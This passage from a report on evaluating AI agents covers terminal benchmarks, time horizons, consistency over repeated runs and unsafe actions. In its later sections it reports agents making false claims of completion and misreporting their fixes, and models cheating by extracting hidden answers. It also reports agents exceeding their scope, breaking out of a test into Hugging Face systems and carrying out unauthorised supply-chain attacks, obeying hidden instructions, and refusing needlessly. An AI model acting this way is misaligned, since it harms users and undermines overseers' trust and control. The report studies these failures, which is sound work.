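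Lv and colleagues started with 76,155 sessions in which the agent had tools available. They removed automated messages and sampled candidates from the rest, keeping roughly the original mix of requests. They sampled before filtering for quality so that the stricter filters could not change the target mix. Excluding vague requests, sessions containing secrets, and work that no program could check left 281 tasks. For each task, they rebuilt the files the agent had worked on, rewrote the request so that it made sense without the earlier conversation, and wrote a verifier.

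The mix of tasks is quite different from that of a test for system administrators. The largest group, 88 tasks, is questions about data or code, and another 63 tasks involve fixing code. Only 24 fall under running commands. Three of those involve installing software or setting up an environment, whereas 18 of all the tasks are requests for a game in a single web page.

Lv and colleagues also compared the mix of tasks in their own and other tests with the mix in the employees' requests, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Their own test scored 0.146 and Terminal-Bench 2.0 scored 0.905. They note that a high score means only that a test differs from this group's work, since other users may have different needs. *WildClawBench* runs agents in the real OpenClaw software, but its 60 tasks are invented, such as clipping the goals from footage of a football match.

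Fourteen models each had three trials per task, with a limit of ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with an average of 65.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 65.0%, and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, came last with 42.7%. When Lv and colleagues rescored the trials with a limit of 15 minutes, the average over all models rose only from 55.8% to 56.2%. They later built another 34 tasks from newer sessions by the same procedure. GPT-5.5 led on those with 71.6%, ten points ahead of Opus 4.7, but with so few tasks the change in first place may be due to chance. Neither set has published scores for any model newer than these.

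The difference between success and failure can be small. In one task, a program could leak secret access tokens by copying them into an error message, and the agent had to pass the message through an existing function that removes them. Lv and colleagues report 18 successful trials and 26 failures. In one success, GPT-5.5's first edit failed because the text it tried to replace did not match the file. It reread the file, corrected the edit and ran the tests.

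Some of the failed trials contained the right repair but lacked a confirmation message that the instruction required, an omission a user would hardly mind. In others, the agent read only part of the file, deleted functions that the login process needed, and then reported that it had fixed the leak. The verifier gives both kinds of failure a zero.

RealClawBench can also be used to check the claim that Terminal-Bench is a poor guide to real work. Seven of the eight models in the TerminalWorld comparison were also tested on RealClawBench. Their RealClawBench scores have a correlation of about 0.8 with their official Terminal-Bench scores and about 0.5 with their TerminalWorld scores. With seven models, these figures are even less certain than the original 0.20, and the interval for the 0.8 runs from about 0.1 to 0.97. Still, they don't support the idea that tests drawn from real use agree with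 one another and disagree with tests written by experts. MiniMax M2.7 has the lowest score of the seven on all three tests. GPT-5.5 is first or second on Terminal-Bench and RealClawBench but fifth on TerminalWorld, so its low score there may reflect that test's tasks or settings more than a general weakness at real work.

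## Tests that take hours and hundreds of steps

RealClawBench stops agents after ten minutes, and the hand-checked tasks in TerminalWorld need about 15 commands each. But agents now also take on jobs that last for hours. These jobs can be hard even when every command is easy, because the agent has many chances to make a mistake.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a job has 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the job with a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Now suppose the agent also checks its work, and catches and repairs nine errors in ten. Only one step in 1,000 then stays wrong, and 0.999⁵⁰ is about 95%. The benefit of checking grows with the length of the job:

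| Steps | 99% success per step | With nine in ten errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 240 | 9% | 79% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

Steps in a real task are not independent, because one mistake can spoil the steps that follow. After Shlegeris's agent wrongly concluded that its upgrade had finished, it also misread the output of the next command and rebooted a broken machine. Some mistakes are also harder to catch than others. A mistyped command usually produces an error message, and the agent fixes it in the next turn, but the agent may build on a data file in the wrong units for hours because no error appears.

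Jobs also differ from one another, which can greatly change how many an agent completes. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of its jobs and fails 2% of the steps on the other half. Its average error rate is 1% per step. If it failed 1% of the steps on every job, it would complete about 9% of 240-step jobs. Instead it completes about 50%, because every job in the first half succeeds. So neither an average error rate nor a pass rate on short tasks can predict how an agent will do on long jobs.

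Long jobs also cause problems that are rare in short ones. The agent must budget its time, and it may lose early details when the harness shortens its history.

### Partial credit on 46 long tasks

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, July 2026) contains 46 tasks designed to take an agent hundreds of turns. They include speeding up a database, finding bugs in a processor design, reproducing results from research papers and playing Super Mario through typed commands. Few resemble server maintenance. Many start from a deliberately broken program that analyses scientific data. The agent sees a few simple tests, but most of the credit depends on hidden tests with harder inputs, such as renamed fields, missing values or rotated images.

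The verifier divides each task into subtasks and gives each a score between 0 and 1. The reward R for the whole task is their weighted average:

```
R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)
```

Here r₁ is the score for the first subtask and w₁ is its weight. If a task has five equally weighted subtasks, and an agent completes four of them and earns 0.6 on the fifth, its reward R is 0.92. Li and colleagues count a task as passed when R is at least 0.95, so this agent would fail, but its reward would still be much higher than that of an agent that achieved nothing.

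Nearly all the models ran in Terminus 2 with a limit of 90 minutes. An average trial took about 89 minutes, 239 turns and 9.8 million tokens, and cost about $11. In the revised version of the paper, Grok 4.5 did best of the 17 models, passing 28.3% of the tasks, while the average over all models was 6.4%. Each model had only one trial per task, so the 95% confidence interval for Grok 4.5's pass rate is wide, from about 17% to 43%.

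The first version of the paper, dated 13 July, has lower figures that still circulate. It covers 15 models, which averaged 4.3%, and the best was GPT-5.5 with 15.2%. Both versions use the same 46 tasks and threshold. Most of the difference comes from adding Grok 4.5, which passed 13 tasks to GPT-5.5's seven. Li and colleagues also replaced some older results. For example, the average trial of Tencent's Hy3 grew from 91 to 176 minutes, so it seems to have had a longer time limit in the second version. Several of the researchers work at Tencent.

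Li and colleagues intended the scores to be low. They repeatedly ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on candidate tasks, adjusted the tasks until they were difficult, and then kept 46 of 120. As with Terminal-Bench, the pass rates therefore don't measure how often agents fail at long jobs in general.

Most failed trials still earned partial credit, which pass rates don't count. Of the 690 trials in the first version, 30 passed, 227 scored below 0.05, and the other 433 fell in between. Of those 433, 73 scored at least 0.75.

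### Running out of time and stopping too early

Li and colleagues sorted the 660 failed trials of the original 15 models by how they ended. In 518 of them (79%), the agent was still working when the 90 minutes ran out. Most of these agents were far from finished, and their average reward ranged from 0.10 to 0.35 depending on the model. The researchers conclude that agents can take many correct actions in sequence but often can't produce a finished product in time.

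This explanation is incomplete, because a time limit also penalises slow models, which may fail even when their approach is correct. In the researchers' later tests, one turn took between 23 and 141 seconds depending on the model, and agents spent roughly half to three quarters of each trial waiting for the model's reply.

In another 124 failed trials (19%), the agent stopped on its own. Some agents had made little progress. Kimi K2.6 had an average reward of only 0.11 when it stopped early. Others had nearly finished and evidently treated the task as complete. In one such task, the agent has to change how DuckDB, a database program, plans its answers to queries, so that a standard set of queries runs faster but still returns the correct results. Kimi K2.7 Code stopped at a reward of 0.92.

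A careful programmer would have kept the original program, run both versions on many more queries and compared their answers and running times. An optimisation can pass every visible test and still give a wrong answer for a query with a missing value. Programmers have to look for such a fault deliberately, because there is no sign of it on the screen.

Li and colleagues found 14 examples of an agent stopping at a reward of 0.75 or more without passing. Seven of them, each from a different model, come from a single task in which the agent acts as a lawyer in four cases with about 600 documents. These models stopped with rewards between 0.80 and 0.87 and roughly 20 minutes left. They may all have checked their work poorly, but because half of the examples come from one task, an unclear instruction or an overly strict test could also be the cause.

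The legal task has 70 stages, yet Li and colleagues class it as one of the easier ones because models earned at least half the credit on average. A puzzle task with four stages is in the harder group. A mistake in one legal case probably has little effect on the next, which would make the task less demanding than its length suggests.

### Three hours and a verifier that sends agents back

Three months later, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the limit to three hours and added 31 tasks, for a total of 77. It also repaired faults in the original tasks and in the software that ran them, which may have caused some of the low rewards in July. The verifier now measures the reward every 30 minutes, which shows whether an agent is still making progress.

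Thirty of the new tasks ask the agent to reproduce the behaviour of a program it cannot see. One of them concerns nginx, a widely used web server. An administrator writes rules that tell nginx how to handle each web address, and several rules may match the same address. A simple case looks like this:

```
location /img/    { return 200 "A"; }
location ~ \.png$ { return 200 "B"; }
```

The first rule returns A for everything in the folder `/img/`, and the second returns B for every address that ends in `.png`. A request for `/img/cat.png` matches both. nginx returns B, because a pattern normally takes precedence over a folder. If the administrator writes `^~` before `/img/`, nginx returns A. The agent sees records of requests and has to work out the rules of precedence, then write a program that follows them. In this type of task, the agent gets six example scenarios and the verifier tests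 the program on three others, so memorising the examples helps little.

Fifteen models took the new test, all at a very high effort setting. These six solved the most tasks:

| Model | Tasks solved, of 77 | Model calls per task | Estimated cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 37 (48.1%) | 214 | $397 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 (41.6%) | 175 | $68 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 (22.1%) | 171 | $32 |
| Tencent hy4 | 15 (19.5%) | 79 | $4 |
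| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15 (19.5%) | 836 | $37 |
| GLM-5.3 | 12 (15.6%) | 137 | $19 |

The best score rose from 28.3% to 48.1% between July and October, but this doesn't measure progress because the increase comes almost entirely from 30 new tasks about unseen programs. GPT-6 Astra solved 24 of those and only 13 of the other 47, which are the original 46 plus one. Its score on those 47 was 27.7%, slightly less than Grok 4.5 managed on the original tasks in half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 of the 47. The repairs make the comparison inexact.

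Most of the hardest tasks required the agent to repair a broken analysis program. These repairs make up 12 of the 24 tasks that no model solved, and eight of the nine on which no model scored above 0.2. On FDE-Bench, by contrast, agents did better at repairs than at new set-ups, probably because a bad configuration is more likely than a faulty analysis program to produce an error message.

The extra time helped. The typical successful trial took 57 minutes, and 42% of the successes came after the first hour. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of its tasks in the first hour, but hy4 typically needed two hours and would have ranked ninth instead of fourth under a one-hour limit. It needed fewer turns per solved task than GPT-5.6 Sol (58 against 68), but each turn took over two minutes. Results from a test with a time limit therefore apply only to users who have a similar amount of time.

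Agents rarely lost progress they had made. Only 65 trials ended with a reward more than 0.05 below its level after 30 or 60 minutes, and most of these involved games or puzzles, where a bad move can be impossible to undo. Trials tended to score lower when the agent repeated the same command many times in a row, and higher when it made more file edits. But among trials that failed after the full three hours, these patterns did not show which agents had got further.

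The new harness also runs the verifier whenever an agent says it has finished, and sends the agent back to continue if the work is not good enough. GPT-6 Astra typically made its first such claim after seven minutes. In trials that they never solved, GPT-6 Astra made 24 claims on average and MiniMax M3 made 58. Across all models, 92% of the claims came from trials that never passed. This figure exaggerates the problem, because a failing agent can make dozens of false claims while a successful one needs only one true claim. Still, an agent that says it is finished after seven minutes of a three-hour task deserves little trust. The pass rates would very probably have been lower than those in the table if each trial had ended at the first claim, as it would in ordinary use.

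The cost estimates are higher than what most users would pay, since they ignore the discount for text that the model has recently read. They can still help users decide when to stop a run. The third hour accounted for about a fifth of the successes and, by these estimates, half of the total spending.

### Projects that would take people days or months

*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, February 2026) had earlier reached similar conclusions with larger software projects. Its 20 tasks would take an expert more than 1,000 minutes each on average, compared with about 207 for Terminal-Bench 2.0. They include building programs from scratch, adding features and fixing bugs, and the average project has over 15,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, passing 16.7% of its trials. Most tasks stalled before they were 30% complete.

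Feng and colleagues started from 958 university assignments and 50 working projects, and discarded the many assignments that Codex could already do. This selection partly explains the low scores, and may also have put Codex at a disadvantage against Claude Code. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones would probably do considerably better.

Two other findings are more likely to last. First, Feng and colleagues separately tested the features that had worked before the agent started. Depending on the model, the agent broke at least one of them in 12% to 30% of trials, although on average over 98% of these older checks still passed. A user who tested only the new feature would miss the damage. Second, agents improved a little when they saw the results of failed tests and tried again, but much more when a person gave them a plan or guided them along the way.

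The three projects in Terminal-Bench Challenges are larger still. Terminal-Bench (2026) introduced them in June as work that would take a team of experts months. Agents have no time limit, and they get the complete set of tests at the start. In the first experiments, Terminal-Bench let agents work for 12 hours:

- **A faster compiler.** The agent has to speed up the program that translates code in the Rust programming language into a form computers can run. Claude Opus 4.8 made no significant improvement, and some of its attempts made things worse.
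- **A very small AI server.** The agent has to write software that runs a large language model, in a single file of under 25 kilobytes. Opus 4.8 came close to the required accuracy but did not reach it within the size limit, and it never started on speed.
- **A graphics program.** The agent has to draw 3D scenes without a web browser or a graphics chip. Claude Fable 5 passed 96.4% of the tests for the older version of the WebGL graphics standard, but only 20.5% for the newer one.

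Terminal-Bench reports two habits that held the agents back. They were reluctant to throw away large parts of their code and try a different approach, so they stopped making progress. They also ran the full set of tests, which could take over 20 minutes, when a few short ones would have checked their latest change. Neither habit matters much in a ten-minute task. These were early trials with models from the first half of the year, so they are better evidence of how agents get stuck than of what current agents can do.

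### Measuring difficulty in human time

The number of commands is a poor measure of a task's size. An agent that checks 254 addresses one at a time uses many commands, but it is only repeating one short job. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, instead measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, which mostly involve software, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task about six times. METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time, which can be written as:

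```
success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)
```

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2, so h, the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon is measured in the time a person needs, not the time the agent works, which is usually much less.

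METR also reports an 80% horizon. Setting the success rate to 0.8 gives t = h × (1/4)^(1/b), which can be far shorter than h. If h is 12 hours and b is 0.6 (a value chosen for illustration), the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes.

METR's estimates of the 50% horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The confidence interval for the last estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to estimate its limit precisely. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

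Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update to the test added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

The human completion times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about those times. The growth rate changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Cheating can also make a result unreliable. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended heavily on how METR counted the trials in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden answers.

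Critics such as Naam (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*) argue that horizons greatly overstate the length of real jobs that agents can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated a 46% success rate in October on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks, well below what a 12-hour horizon would suggest. METR also warns that its tasks are tidier than most paid work and that horizons differ greatly between fields.

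### What a long horizon implies for a short job

A competent person needs perhaps five minutes to find a computer on a home network and log in. With a 12-hour horizon and the same illustrative value of 0.6 for b, the formula predicts about 95% success on a task that long. This fits the impression that current agents usually manage such jobs, but there are several reasons not to rely on the figure.

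The curve may have the wrong shape for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that every doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, the difficulty for AI hardly changed. The illustrative curve predicts 97% success on a two-minute task and 87% on a 30-minute one, but on Fithian's analysis the two rates should be nearly the same, so a user can't assume that AI is more likely to succeed at a shorter task within this range.

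Human times also depend on who does the work. METR's professionals start each task without background knowledge, as a new employee would. An administrator who knows the network may finish in five minutes what would take METR's professionals half an hour, so users who compare their own times with METR's will tend to underestimate how hard a task is for an agent.

GPT-5's success rate varied widely among tasks of similar length. Its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it was expected to succeed half the time, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded in every attempt at about a third of them, failed in every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, it would have succeeded in all six attempts on only one task in 64. Success evidently depends a great deal on what a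 task requires, not only on how long it is. For example, an agent may fail at a five-minute job every time because it doesn't know one particular program.

Someone who lets an agent run unsupervised on a home server would most like to know its 99% horizon, the length of job that it fails only once in a hundred attempts. METR does not publish this figure. Measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

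## Consistency over repeated runs and unwanted actions

An average pass rate doesn't show whether an agent succeeds every time or whether it changes things it wasn't asked to change. Both matter to anyone who gives an agent the same kind of job every week.

### Two agents with the same average

If an agent solves a task with probability p, and its trials are independent, it solves the task k times in a row with probability p^k. The expected value of pass^k on a test with N tasks is the average of these probabilities:

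```
pass^k = (p₁^k + p₂^k + … + pN^k) / N
```

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, credit the measure to a 2024 paper by Yao and colleagues, who tested agents on customer-service work. With k = 1 it is the ordinary pass rate. For larger k, two agents with the same pass rate can get very different results. In this table, agent A has an 80% chance on every task, while agent B always solves four tasks in five and never solves the fifth:

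| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 80% | 80% |
| Solved at least once in three trials | 99% | 80% |
| Solved in all three trials (pass^3) | 51% | 80% |
| Solved in all ten trials (pass^10) | 11% | 80% |

For an average pass rate a, the expected pass^k ranges from a^k, when every task is equally hard for the agent, to a, when the agent solves each task either always or never.

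Agent B is easier to work with because its user soon learns which job it cannot do and does that one by hand. Agent A may fail at any job on any day, so its user has to check every result. A second try helps Agent A more, but only if the user notices the failure and the first attempt did no damage.

Estimating pass^3 takes at least three trials per task. With exactly three, researchers count the tasks the agent solved every time. With more, they can calculate the share of possible groups of three trials that contain no failure. If an agent solved a task in four of five trials, four of the ten possible groups contain no failure, so the estimate for that task is 40%. Cubing its 80% success rate would give 51%, and this method overestimates pass^3 on average.

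### The same Rails tasks three times

The published totals from one recent programming test are enough to work out an agent's consistency almost exactly. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) reported results on 2 September for 17 models on Ruby on Rails, a framework for building web applications. Each model made three attempts at each of 21 small tasks in one application's code, for a total of 63 runs per model.

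Claude Fable 5.1 passed 58 of the 63 runs (92%) and solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. It failed the remaining task all three times. Its other two failures were on either one task or two, so it solved 19 or 18 tasks every time, which makes its pass^3 either 90% or 86%. If it had had the same 92% chance of passing on every task, its pass^3 would have been about 78%.

So Fable 5.1 resembles agent B more than agent A. If its five failures had been spread at random over the 63 runs, the chance of at least one task failing all three times would have been about 1 in 190. Claude Opus 5 also had five failures, and the same task stopped both models.

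A failure that happens on every run often has an identifiable cause. The older Claude Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a task whose instruction resembled the report of a security test. Passing them would have raised its score from 90% to 95%. Fable 5.1 read the same report and fixed every problem in it. Kryukov and Petrov suggest that the newer model is less likely to mistake a security task for a security problem.

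The test is small, so the difference between Fable 5.1's official score and the roughly 95% it achieved in preliminary runs amounts to only about two runs. GLM 5.3 Flash, a cheap model from Z.ai, passed 52 of 63 runs both before and after its release, although it could have failed different tasks each time.

Three successes in a row also prove little about how reliably an agent performs a single task. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a hundred attempts, an evaluator would need to see it succeed about 300 times in a row.

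### Everyday tasks with conflicting records

In *ShellBench*, agents work through a terminal and other tools, but the hard part is usually making sense of somebody's emails, calendars, receipts and chat logs, so it is not mainly a test of shell commands. The researchers started from about 10.5 million requests that users of personal AI assistants had agreed to share. They grouped similar requests, had a language model describe a typical scenario for each of 233 groups, and asked developers to build tasks from these scenarios. Four people other than the developer reviewed each of the 100 tasks. The median workspace holds about 188 files.

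In one task, the user wants a restaurant that four friends can reach, afford and eat at. A saved web page lists one restaurant as open that evening, but an email shows it is closed for a private event. Another has a table, but at the more distant of its two branches. The agent has to recommend one place and name the files it relied on for the budget and the timing.

Twelve models attempted each task three times at each of three effort settings, in up to five harnesses, making 53,100 runs in November 2026. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average pass rate, 62.5%. It solved 75.1% of the tasks at least once in three attempts and 48.8% all three times. The share it solved all three times was 54.7% in Codex, its best harness, and 37.7% in Claude Code.

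Models with nearly the same average pass rate differed in consistency here too. In the OpenClaw harness, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 49.3% of its runs and Meta's Muse Wonder Full passed 48.7%. But Opus 5.5 solved 32.3% of the tasks every time, while Muse Wonder Full solved only 24.3% every time.

The marking makes these agents look less consistent than they are, because a run passes only if it meets every requirement, and some are easy to miss without harming the user much. Of 531 runs on the restaurant task, 522 chose the right place, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they did not name all the required files. Without the requirements about naming sources and rejecting outdated information, Astra's average rises to 74.7%.

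GPT-6.1 Sol, itself one of the twelve models, marked 90 of the 100 tasks. When 40 unchanged answers were marked automatically more than once, six received both a pass and a fail. Such errors matter more for pass^3, which requires all three runs to pass, than for an average. If a judge wrongly fails one good answer in twenty, an agent that is right every time gets an average of 95% but a pass^3 of 86%.

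A test of agents on Apple computers had a similar result, using a script instead of an AI judge to check the final state of the machine. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes the test, MacAgentBench, whose 676 tasks often combine typed commands with mouse clicks. For example, an agent may have to read a version number in the terminal and then set a reminder in another program. Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw solved 73.7% of the tasks on the first attempt. The best set-up, presumably the same one, solved 85.2% at least once in four attempts and 58.6% all four times.

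The last column of this table gives the consistency each agent would have if all tasks were equally hard for it. The last row repeats the Terminal-Bench 2.0 results for GPT-5-mini.

| Test and model | Average | At least once | Every time | Every time, if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rails, Claude Fable 5.1 (3 runs) | 92% | 95% | 86% or 90% | 78% |
| ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra (3 runs) | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% | 24% |
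| MacAgentBench, best set-up (4 runs) | 73.7% | 85.2% | 58.6% | 30% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5-mini (3 runs) | 29.6% | 43% | 18% | 3% |

In every row, the agent is much more consistent than you would expect from its average alone, because it reliably solves some tasks and never solves others. But in the last three rows, about a quarter of the tasks had mixed results. On those tasks, a user who has seen the agent succeed once cannot count on it succeeding again.

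The drop was smaller when Kamiński and colleagues tested 24 models on 750 tasks that require outside tools such as databases and file stores. The best model solved 51% of the tasks in all three attempts, and the strongest models scored only seven or eight points higher on a single attempt. The drop was probably smaller partly because the tools returned the same recorded responses in each attempt. On a real network, the same request can be harder on one day than on another.

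### Correct work that breaks a safety requirement

*ShellBench* also checks whether agents do things they should not. In one task, an agent arranging a clinic appointment may use a private calendar entry to choose the time, but must not reveal the entry in its reply. Agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of all runs.

That figure counts omissions as well as harmful actions. In the tasks chosen for public release, the safety requirement that agents broke most often was to make sure that somebody would collect a child from school. They broke it in 79.5% of runs, and an answer failed if it did not mention the child. By the researchers' own reading, an agent can fail six of the ten most frequently broken safety requirements in those tasks just by not mentioning something. A failure closer to real damage occurred in a task about freight bills, where the agent recommended a duplicate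 or otherwise incorrect payment in 40.3% of runs.

The automatic judge also made mistakes. People who checked a sample of its decisions on safety requirements disagreed with 7 of its 17 fails and 3 of its 84 passes. But about 94% of all its decisions on these requirements were passes, so even a small share of wrong passes could cancel out the wrong fails, and the true figure may be higher or lower than 15.7%.

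The agent met every correctness requirement in 26,151 runs, but in 2,589 of those (9.9%) it broke a safety requirement. A user who looked only at the finished work would probably have accepted most of those 2,589 runs.

### Harmful actions in a simulated office

*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, April 2026) tests for harmful actions more directly. Agents type shell commands to operate working imitations of Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Google Docs and Google Drive. Twenty of the 44 tasks are ordinary office work. The other 24 give the agent a chance to do harm, for example by sending confidential figures to an outsider, deleting protected emails or obeying an instruction hidden in a document.

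The verifier compares each service's database before and after the trial. On the safety tasks, scores run from −1 to 1. An agent that does nothing gets 0, and one that takes a harmful action can get a negative score. The unsafe action rate is the share of safety trials with a score below 0. A score of at least 0.8 counts as completing the task safely.

Each model attempted every task five times. These are the results in OpenClaw, with instructions for using the services and ten general rules, five of them about safety:

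| Model | Ordinary tasks solved | Unsafe action rate | Safety tasks completed safely | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 23% | 50% | 27% |
| GLM-5 | 60% | 23% | 48% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 10% | 48% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 13% | 48% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 7% | 41% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% | 23% | 26% | 51% |

The most and least successful models have the same unsafe action rate, and the correlation between the first two columns is about −0.1. Six models are too few to rule out a relationship, and each rate is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the unsafe action rate is 8% to 40% for Opus 4.6 and 0% to 15% for GPT-5.4.

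A low rate of harmful actions can also mean that an agent did very little. Without the instructions and rules, the six models solved at most 8% of the ordinary tasks in OpenClaw and took harmful actions in at most 4% of the safety trials. GPT-5.4's 7% rate is partly due to needless refusals. It declined 39 trials after reading a warning that authentication was disabled, a side effect of the simulation. It continued after the same warning in Codex.

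Some of the harm came from agents extending a reasonable task past the point where the user would have stopped, as in Shlegeris's unrequested upgrade. Opus 4.6, asked for a one-time mailbox cleanup, created more than 23 permanent filters. Sonnet 4.6, asked to lock down sensitive files, also removed public access to a blog draft that its owner had shared on purpose.

Safety rules sometimes backfired. In one task, a legal document forbids changing a set of contracts before notifying the client. Sonnet 4.6 never broke this condition in OpenClaw. In Claude Code, it noticed the condition but treated it as one of the hidden instructions it was supposed to ignore under the safety rules, and changed all five contracts.

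The harness also affected how often the weakest model took harmful actions. With the full instructions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite took them in 23% of its safety trials in OpenClaw, which allows only six shell commands by default, and in 33% in Gemini CLI, the highest rate for any combination of model and harness with those instructions. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to Gemini CLI's design, which can let an action go ahead when a safety check fails.

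All these rates come from tasks designed to cause mistakes, so they don't predict how often an agent will do harm in ordinary use. The models also date from early 2026.

### Developers' own tests and a conflicting result

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a cybersecurity exercise and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI applies in its products, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

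OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in September, also compares the two on more than 54,000 simulated tasks based on the company's internal use of Codex. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. It was also less likely to take destructive actions, such as losing data or getting around controls, in simulated workplaces. The Codex comparison probably matters most to ordinary users, because the tasks were not all designed as traps. But it counts flags without giving Sol's rate, so Astra's rate could still be high or low.

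A model that scores 0% may still overstep. OpenAI added a similar caution to the system card six days after publishing it. Developers also tend to train models against recent failures, so a new model may do better on a test inspired by a recent incident than in a different situation where it could overstep.

The UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite ranking in a different simulation. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack (tampering with software that the target relies on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 did this in none of a smaller set of tests. In some runs, Astra attacked targets despite instructions that anything not listed was out of bounds.

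Both results can be correct. The institute counted completed attacks, and completing one takes skill as well as a willingness to break the rules, so some of the weaker models may have tried and failed. The institute also tested Astra without OpenAI's usual safeguards and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation. Still, the difference is too large for OpenAI's 0% to describe Astra's behaviour in general.

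Anthropic's results are more mixed than OpenAI's. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, did about as well as Opus 4.8 in tests of its behaviour and slightly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview. It still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted. Analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that it recognised these actions as violations as it took them. If so, clearer rules alone would not have prevented them.

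### Whether better models make fewer such errors

On *ShellBench*, stronger models mostly broke fewer safety requirements:

| Model | Average pass rate | Runs that broke a safety requirement | The same, among runs with correct work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 9.4% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 12.2% | 6.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 9.7% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 20.6% | 13.8% |
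| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 16.2% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 24.4% | 20.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 20.6% | 7.9% |

Across all twelve models, the correlation between the first two columns of figures is about −0.7. Some of this is automatic, because a run that breaks a safety requirement cannot pass and incomplete answers often break one. The last column removes most of that effect by counting only runs in which the agent met every correctness requirement. The correlation then weakens to about −0.4, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.8 to 0.2. Kimi K3.1 Pro does as well as Fable 5.2 on this measure, and Luna is close behind. However, the comparison may make weak models look better than they are, since the tasks they get right are probably the easier ones.

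Greater capability should reduce some unwanted actions more than others. Gemini CLI reportedly lost Gupta's files because it did not notice that a command had failed. Models that read output more carefully should make fewer mistakes of this kind, just as they make fewer mistakes that only make them fail the task. But an agent that goes beyond its task may understand the situation well. It may get around a restriction because that is the quickest way to finish, and a more capable agent can find more ways to get around it.

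OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but decided against it. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model was better at complex tasks and less likely to give up before finishing. It was also more likely to carry on without asking permission, sometimes with unsafe outside tools. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles and still keep it within its permitted scope.

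Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's assessment that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Users who read only the closing message then have a harder time finding the remaining errors. For example, if an agent could not back up a database before changing the settings, its user needs to know that before making any more changes.

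Newer models may do less harm per job but cause no fewer incidents overall, because people give better agents more jobs, longer jobs and passwords that give more access. If the rate of harmful actions per job halves while the number of jobs quadruples, the number of incidents doubles.

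## What distorts a benchmark score

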